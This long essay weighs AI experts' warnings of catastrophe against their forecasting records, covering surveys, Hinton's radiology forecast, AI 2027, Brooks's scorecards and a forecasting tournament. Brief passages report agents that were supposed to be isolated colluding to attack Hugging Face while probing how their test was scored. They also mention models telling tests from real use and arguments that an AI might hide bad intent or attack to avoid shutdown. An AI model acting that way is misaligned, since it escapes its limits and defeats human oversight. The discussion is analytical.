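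Campaigners sometimes claim more agreement than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. Its evidence includes the 2023 statement on extinction and the finding that 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but 38 percent is a minority. Grace and colleagues did find broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority, but researchers can agree on that without thinking catastrophe is likely.

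The exact percentages should also be treated with caution, because the wording of a question affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. They also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, though the two questions mean almost the same thing. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

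In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That sounds far more alarming than 5 percent, but "bad" includes outcomes well short of extinction.

The low response rate is another weakness, since researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but people within a group can still differ in how worried they are. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard is an extreme example of selection, since most of them had presumably come because the subject already interested them. When researchers asked them a similar question before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

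### What the agreement is worth

Even a perfect survey of 1,321 people would not provide 1,321 independent pieces of evidence. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, because some people guess too high and others too low. But if everyone has read the same misleading paper, the average will contain its mistake however many people answer.

How much averaging people's answers improves accuracy depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When *n* people's errors have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. Nobody knows the real correlation for the 1,321 answers, but if it were 0.2, their average would be about as accurate as that of five independent answers. Surveying a million more researchers would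 not raise that number above five.

AI researchers can easily share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and read the same accounts of how AI might escape control. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says that other people recognised 20 years ago that AI might become smarter than humans, and that he realised only a few years ago that this was a real risk that might come quite soon. His agreement may therefore add less support to their view than an independent judgement would.

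Hinton's warning adds a judgement about neural networks that earlier writers could not have made. He explains in an interview that the worry had seemed silly while the networks were far worse than people at vision and language. He changed his mind as the technology he had helped invent improved. Shared training doesn't force researchers to agree, since LeCun worked with Hinton early in his career but rejects the warning.

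Field found signs of shared outlooks on both sides. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could simply turn it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to be more worried. Counting these as separate opinions may mean counting a single outlook several times. The AI safety researchers in the sample were by far the most concerned, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

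The sceptics' opinions have a different weakness. Of Field's respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This idea, that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gain resources, is central to many arguments for catastrophe. The least worried respondents tended to know least about such ideas, so some of them may never have considered the argument they seemed to reject. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes experts worry.

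### Evidence from present systems

Defenders of the warnings can also point to evidence that does not depend on anyone's prediction. When I. J. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, he had nothing like them to test. Researchers can now give an AI system a task and see whether it deceives people, breaks rules or resists instructions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, collects much of this research. The report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently, but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. It also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes it harder to discover dangerous behaviour before a model is released. A sceptic who distrusts Bengio can look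 up the underlying studies, repeat some of the experiments and publish different results, which is not possible with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

The attack on Hugging Face in July provided evidence from outside the laboratory. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored.

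The incident supports the second premise, that people may fail to give AI the aims they want, because OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company. It gives some support to the third, since the agents got past the limits OpenAI had set. But they were seeking information about a test, not power over people, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it realised what had happened. Hinton has compared the episode to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was a serious warning but not a catastrophe.

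Evidence from present systems can't test the most important steps in the case for catastrophe. Nobody has an AI far more capable than people in every field, so researchers can't observe what goals it would have or whether methods that control weaker systems would still work on it. They also can't test whether such an AI could defeat a determined effort by governments and companies to stop it. They have to reason from weaker systems, much as Hinton reasoned from early image-recognition programs to the future of radiology.

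Some people who warn of catastrophe also argue that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger either. A sceptic can fairly complain that no number of reassuring tests would refute this part of the argument. Supporting it takes other evidence, such as tests in which models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

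### Readers who cannot judge the arguments

If many AI experts barely know one of the central ideas, a senator or voter can't be expected to decide on her own whether the warnings are right. She can read the *International AI Safety Report*, but then she has to trust its writers to have chosen and interpreted the studies fairly.

A novice who is advised to judge only the arguments still has to decide whom to believe, without being told how. If she ignores track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, she has to rely more on prizes, numbers of signatures and guesses about people's motives. She may also believe whoever sounds most confident, but confidence would have been a poor guide to whom to trust about radiology in 2016.

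Hinton cites the record when it favours him. He told The Guardian that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to one another, but that "it's all happened." If that success is a reason to listen to him now, his failed prediction about radiologists has to count too, and so do the mistakes of the people who called such agents science fiction.

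## The case for weighing the record of both sides

Some people accept that Hinton's failed forecast is evidence about his warning, but think its weight depends on how closely the two claims resemble each other. If Hinton had once picked the wrong winner of an election, nobody would trust him less about AI. If he had predicted that AI would escape its developers' control by 2020, that mistake would count heavily against a similar warning today. His forecast about radiologists falls in between, since it was about AI but failed largely because of how hospitals work.

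They also apply the same test to people who dismiss the danger, so LeCun's mistakes about AI count against his reassurances, just as Hinton's count against his warnings.

### Three rules for keeping score

To compare two sides fairly, people need rules that they can agree on before they know whom the rules will favour:

1. Count all of a person's predictions, not a chosen few.
2. Score capability forecasts, deployment forecasts and risk warnings separately.
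3. Take account of how confident the person claimed to be.

The website Boys Who Cried AI is an archive of failed predictions, so readers can't learn from it how often AI scientists are right, even if every entry is accurate. Its entry *Geoffrey Hinton* includes his statement that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The compiler cites growth in the number of American radiologists as proof that he was wrong. But Hinton was predicting capability, and the number of radiologists is evidence about deployment. The compiler also leaves out Hinton's remark that it might take ten years, though the entry does keep the words "completely obvious", which show readers how sure he was.

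The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) page takes the opposite approach by publishing forecasts that its editors can check within about a year, never changing the wording, and grading every one. Of ten forecasts from 2025, the editors counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their success rate is 20 percent if partial hits count as failures and 70 percent if they count as successes. The editors advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion because the editors grade their own forecasts.

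In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives a reason for the second rule. He thinks that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economy-wide change move at different speeds, and that many forecasters go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. Someone can be good at judging one of these speeds and bad at judging another.

For the third rule, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 95 percent chance scores 0.90, and one who gave it a 60 percent chance scores 0.36. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Hinton gave no number in 2016, but anyone who calls a forecast completely obvious deserves a score close to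 0.90 when it fails. Forecasters can protect their reputations by saying only that something "might" happen, because a claim that vague can't be scored this way.

### What one miss does to a warning

An invented example shows how much a failed forecast should change a reader's mind. Before hearing from a scientist, the reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a serious risk and a 70 percent chance that the scientist is a reliable judge of that risk. A reliable judge warns 80 percent of the time if the risk is serious and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. An unreliable judge warns half the time either way.

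The scientist warns her. The chance that he would do so is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 percent, if the risk is serious, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 29 percent, if it isn't. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 71 to 29, or about 2.4. It raises her odds that the risk is serious from 1:9 to about 2.4:9, which is a probability of about 21 percent.

She then learns that one of his earlier forecasts failed. Suppose that reliable judges make such an error 30 percent of the time and unreliable ones 60 percent. The error is half as likely to come from a reliable judge, so it changes the odds that he is reliable from 7 to 3 to 7 to 6, or about 54 percent. When she works out the effect of his warning again with 54 percent in place of 70, her belief in the risk comes to about 18 percent. If reliable judges make such errors only 10 percent of the time, the miss does more damage:

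| What she knows about his record | Chance that he is reliable, leaving the warning aside | Her belief in the risk after his warning |
|---|---|---|
| No failed forecast | 70% | 21% |
| An error that reliable judges make 30% of the time | 54% | 18% |
| An error that reliable judges make 10% of the time | 28% | 13.5% |
| Proof that he is unreliable | 0% | 10% |

These error rates depend on how closely the old forecast resembles the new warning. If good and bad judges of AI risk are equally likely to misjudge how hospitals hire, a mistake about hiring doesn't help her tell them apart, and she should stay at 21 percent. But if the mistake came from a habit that would also spoil a judgement about risk, such as ignoring practical obstacles, good judges would make it much less often than bad ones.

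Discrediting him only removes the evidence that he supplied, so a bad record doesn't push her belief below the 10 percent she started with unless he is worse than chance, meaning more likely to warn when the risk isn't serious than when it is. If he warned 40 percent of the time when the risk was serious and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, his warning would lower her belief to about 7 percent. An alarmist who would have warned her either way isn't worse than chance, so his warning leaves her belief at 10 percent.

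Suppose the reader also listens to a second scientist, whom she trusts just as much but who dismisses the danger. Suppose too that a reliable judge dismisses the danger 80 percent of the time when it isn't serious and 20 percent of the time when it is. If the two scientists reached their views independently, those views cancel out, and her estimate of the chance that the danger is serious returns to 10 percent. Now suppose that each scientist has one failed forecast of the kind that reliable judges make only 10 percent of the time. If she looks up only the warner's mistake, her estimate falls to about 6 percent, and if she looks up only the other scientist's, it rises to about 16 percent. If she looks up both, it stays at 10 percent. Because the two records are equally bad, her estimate changes only if she checks one and not the other.

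### Forecasts that were too fast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has also made some of the boldest forecasts about AI. On 10 March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) reported this as a threat to thousands of programming jobs, although Amodei had said that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted.

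Amodei didn't make clear whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses the most generous reading, code at Anthropic itself. It estimates that about seven months after the forecast, AI was writing around half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged, or accepted into their shared programs. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. By then, Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before qualifying this as true "on many teams". In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the figure at over 80 percent of merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. Amodei missed his date, but AI's share of Anthropic's code has since moved much closer to 90 percent.

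Other people have graded the same forecast differently. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the forecast, suggests that AI might by then have been generating 90 percent or more of all new lines of code. The blogger had no data, and thought that much of this code was for programs that nobody would have written before. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked the forecast false and said the number of lines was not a relevant measure. If AI mostly adds new code, its share can rise to 90 percent while programmers write as much as they did before.

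Redwood's researcher also tried to allow for Amodei's confidence. If "three to six months" meant about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, Amodei had left a 35 percent chance that the forecast would fail, as it did. The researcher had expected it to fail, giving that result a little more than twice the probability Amodei did, and claims a little over one "bit" of credit for this. By this measure the miss was modest, and the researcher was more troubled that Amodei hadn't admitted it. The researcher also sees about a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over the world within ten years, so people who fear AI can also think that its developers exaggerate how fast it is improving.

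The scenario *AI 2027* contains many forecasts with dates and numbers, and its authors have graded their own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year in the scenario was taking about 18 months. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion.

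They had also expected AI to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Flaws in the test may explain part of this miss. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of the test's 500, and found that at least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82, had faulty checks that reject correct answers. Even a flawless programmer might therefore have struggled to reach 85 percent.

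In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. But it had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Dropping them is reasonable when estimating how fast AI is improving today, but the old misses should count when judging how well the authors forecast. Their biggest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, as measured by a survey. They also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

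In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. By the time they published, their medians were later. He also says that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that the detail is valuable. Events are running behind the scenario, but this counts against them less than it would if they had been nearly certain of 2027.

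Kokotajlo's record also includes a 2021 blog post about what AI would be like by 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander praises the post as almost entirely right, though he helped write *AI 2027* and is hardly a neutral judge. Alexander lists a few misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened sooner, in late 2022. He was also too pessimistic about AI-generated propaganda, expecting a rise that did not come.

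On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. This new forecast should not count as a success for the group unless it comes true.

Taylor's collection suggests that forecasts of rapid AI progress often fail. It includes 12 predictions about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025, and Taylor judged only one of them simply correct. Elon Musk, for instance, wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought that AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage would probably arrive in 2025, and Taylor found no strong sign that it had. But Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect the most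 from AI. Forecasts of rapid progress are also over-represented among those already settled, as they are in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

### Forecasts that were too slow

LeCun has made at least one forecast as confident as Hinton's. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move when someone pushes the table. He said a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text, would therefore never learn this, even if it were as powerful as a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, ChatGPT was answering questions of this kind correctly, an improvement he had ruled out even for much larger models. LeCun can reply that a correct sentence is not the same as understanding, and his broader view that AI needs more than text to master the physical world may still be right.

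This failed prediction is fairly relevant to LeCun's reassurance about AI risk, because he thinks today's language models can't lead to human-level AI. If in 2022 he underestimated what they could learn, he may be underestimating them again. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would build an AI system around the present kind of model. That forecast can't be settled before 2028.

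The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, published an essay in Nautilus in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He opened it by mocking Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which had expected progress too soon, then suggested that the field might already be nearing the point where larger models bring diminishing returns. ChatGPT appeared less than nine months later, and AI has improved enormously since. Marcus greatly underestimated the pace of progress, though he should be judged less harshly because he wrote "may", and his complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up better than his title.

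Some people who expect AI to transform the world have also underestimated how fast it would improve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI assumed that better methods would make AI training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The real improvement was about 200 percent, according to Alexander's review of the report, which a reader quotes in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, the same computer would yield 4 times as much at the assumed rate and 243 times as much at the real one. This error would make her dates too late, whereas Palladium's criticism that the report assumed an unrealistic path to transformative AI might suggest that they were too early. Alexander also credits Cotra with coming close on how much companies would spend on computing, and notes that she had said she was least sure of her efficiency estimate.

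AI researchers as a group have moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts has surveyed them on when machines will have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. Their forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

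A revised forecast is weaker evidence of error than a missed date, since the researchers may have been right at first and got carried away when they revised it. Their forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date became earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The large shift in the headline date may therefore partly reflect a change in mood, as well as progress in AI.

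The Forecasting Research Institute has compared its own AI expert panel's forecasts with recent test scores. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. The panel's forecasts about AI use have yet to be resolved, including one in Taylor's list that AI will assist 18 percent of work hours by 2030, up from 2 percent.

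Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers the best test of people who are worried about AI, because it covers all 421 participants in a survey rather than a few famous names. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

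| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
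| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were badly wrong about revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. But even someone who knew the true figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They were among the most alarmed people in the debate, and on the whole they underestimated what AI would do in 2025. They overestimated how much the public would care, as *AI 2027* did.

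Their record on danger was weaker. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk for cyberattacks, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to show much. They erred most in underestimating how far AI could help a novice make a weapon. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, made the same mistake. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well across the benchmarks as those who expected them later.

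Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expect rapid progress predict, but useful only as fast as the doubters predict. Hinton's radiology forecast and the scores on most of the benchmarks fit this pattern. The revenue figures don't fit it, because customers started paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

### Critics who were right

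Brooks has kept a longer and more public record than almost any other critic of AI hype. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. He thinks they have held up well, though if anything he was a little too optimistic.

Several of his doubts about deployment were justified. In 2018 he said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he counts five major cities where Waymo, Google's sister company, ran a service in 2025, and he expects ten by the end of 2026. He said electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 percent. He also said that before 2028 no robot would help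 elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He has seen no convincing demonstration of a robot doing even one such task.

His grading is generous elsewhere. In 2018 he expected the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the big thing. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains in the same scorecard, so they aren't "beyond deep learning".

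Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo already appears to offer this. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because people in a control centre still advise the cars when they get stuck, and other workers close doors that passengers leave open. He has a point, since in 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no such help. A stricter grader would still call the prediction too pessimistic. He added the category about seven years after he made the predictions, and it lets him claim accuracy when something very like the event has happened early. To his credit, he lets the same assisted taxis count against him in his prediction about 50 cities, which he still expects to win.

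The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never, so the prediction holds even if the date was much too optimistic. Someone who warns of a disaster without giving a deadline has a similar advantage. Brooks took more of a risk when he also named a latest date. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused their flights.

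Brooks is unusually careful about the limits of what he knows. In 2018 he considered predicting when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided against it because he had no expertise in the subject. Hinton might have avoided much of the ridicule he received if he had also declined to make predictions about hospital staffing.

Marcus made the only prediction about 2025 that Taylor marked correct without qualification. He and Brundage had listed tasks for a bet about AI's abilities in 2027, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do one, a test of reading comprehension. That correct prediction belongs in Marcus's record alongside his essay about the wall. For 2026, he predicted that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product".

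Other critics have begun to publish predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post, calls *AI 2027* "way off" and offers an alternative, which the blogger published because a private prediction wouldn't count. It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, and that nothing particularly scary will have happened beyond the hype of 2025. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which many people would call scary, though the prediction's wording leaves room for argument. The prediction about self-improvement directly contradicts AI Futures Project's latest forecast, so at least one of the two should prove wrong by the end of 2027.

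## Whether short-run accuracy shows who is right about long-run risk

Anyone can check what Brooks, Marcus and *AI 2027* predicted against what AI has done so far, but the warnings are about what it may do over several decades. People who use the short record to judge the long-run claim assume that someone who forecasts well over two or three years also judges distant dangers well. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the most direct evidence on that assumption.

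### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had proven records on short-range questions. The rest were experts who studied threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants answered 172 questions, some that would be settled within about two years and others about the year 2100.

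According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups' members debated again and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

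They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. An AI that seized power but left people alive would cause neither, so these questions cover less than the "loss of control" that Hinton warns about. The institute gives the overall medians in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives those for AI:

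| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figures for AI come from only about 30 AI specialists, who thought extinction from AI was roughly eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Even so, when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded, even though they considered the risk small.

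Few participants changed their minds during four months of debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most convinced of AI's dangers made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come from machines that don't exist yet. Some participants gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that most teammates appeared only as anonymous usernames.

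The experts were probably not typical of their fields. Commenters under the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' higher estimates may therefore partly reflect who agreed to take part.

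### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, covering nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. On a bell curve, that is the distance between a forecaster in the middle and one who beats 57 percent of the others. Chance could easily have produced a gap that small. Superforecasters did almost exactly as well as experts answering questions in their own fields.

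Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

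The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no change will also be right about catastrophes until the first one happens, so this kind of success is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was. The institute looked at the probabilities they had given to four outcomes:

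| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

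The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it. The experts' better results on AI may therefore reflect their optimism as well as their knowledge.

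Suppose a reader who initially trusts the two groups equally takes those results at face value. Her starting estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1.7 percent, halfway between the groups' medians. The experts gave the four AI outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If she treats this as a likelihood ratio of 2.5, she should give the experts 72 percent of the weight, which raises her estimate to about 2.3 percent. The four outcomes are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them. Treating them as independent would wrongly produce a ratio of about 65 and an estimate of almost 3 percent. Both calculations also assume that people who are better at predicting AI's test scores are better at judging whether AI will kill everyone.

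### Accuracy and worry

If accurate forecasters shared a view of the long-run risks, a layperson could adopt it. The institute looked for such a view by correlating participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. A correlation of 1 would mean that the most accurate people were consistently the most worried, and −1 that they were consistently the least worried. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the institute's words, short-run accuracy gives "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible so far".

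The result weakens one argument against the warnings, that proven forecasters are less worried than the experts. The superforecasters were less worried, but they were no more accurate than the experts on the questions that have resolved. Some other successful forecasters are more worried than the superforecasters. A commenter under the institute's announcement named Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Samotsvety, a forecasting group, which had both done very well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, but admitted that this was a very small sample. Hadshar puts Metaculus's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9 percent, five times the superforecasters' median.

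Thirty-eight questions measure forecasting skill only roughly, so a correlation near zero does not show that track records are worthless. As an invented example, if the correlation between skill and worry were −0.3, with better forecasters less worried, but luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, the correlation between scores and worry would be only about −0.15 (−0.3 multiplied by the square root of 0.25). With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least that strong to be statistically significant, so the institute would have missed the relationship about half the time.

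The risk estimates are rough too. In a survey of the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees argued in the comments that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, since they already had opinions or were used to working with probabilities, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

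The participants were also a select group, which makes any relationship harder to see. Entrance exam scores may be poor predictors of which students at a very selective university will get the best degrees, because nearly all of them did well in the exams, but the exams can still be useful for choosing among all applicants. The large gap between participants and the public suggests that accuracy distinguishes serious forecasters from other people, but it doesn't help much when both sides have serious forecasters.

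Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a person's score also depended on forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Even the AI questions could do little to show which camp forecast better, because an outcome could not favour either camp when both had made the same forecast. According to the institute's original report, which another commenter quotes, the participants most and least concerned about AI risk showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators.

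Sceptics and worried participants disagreed mainly about what a very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Worried participants answered that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and might need to succeed only once. A score on a mathematics test doesn't settle either question. In some teams, sceptics of rapid progress also cited the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI, while others replied that recent progress had been faster than people predicted.

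A larger set of AI questions still would not show who is right about long-run risk, because no question about 2100 has resolved. The institute could only compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about that risk. If the best forecasters had all been worried, readers would have learned what good forecasters believe about the end of the century, but not whether they are right.

### Predicting other people's predictions

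The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward people for good long-run forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Researchers put highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can score these predictions immediately. If the forecasters expect one another to think carefully and answer honestly, their best strategy should be to work out the true answer, since the other team will be trying to do the same.

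Within both groups in the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent overall.

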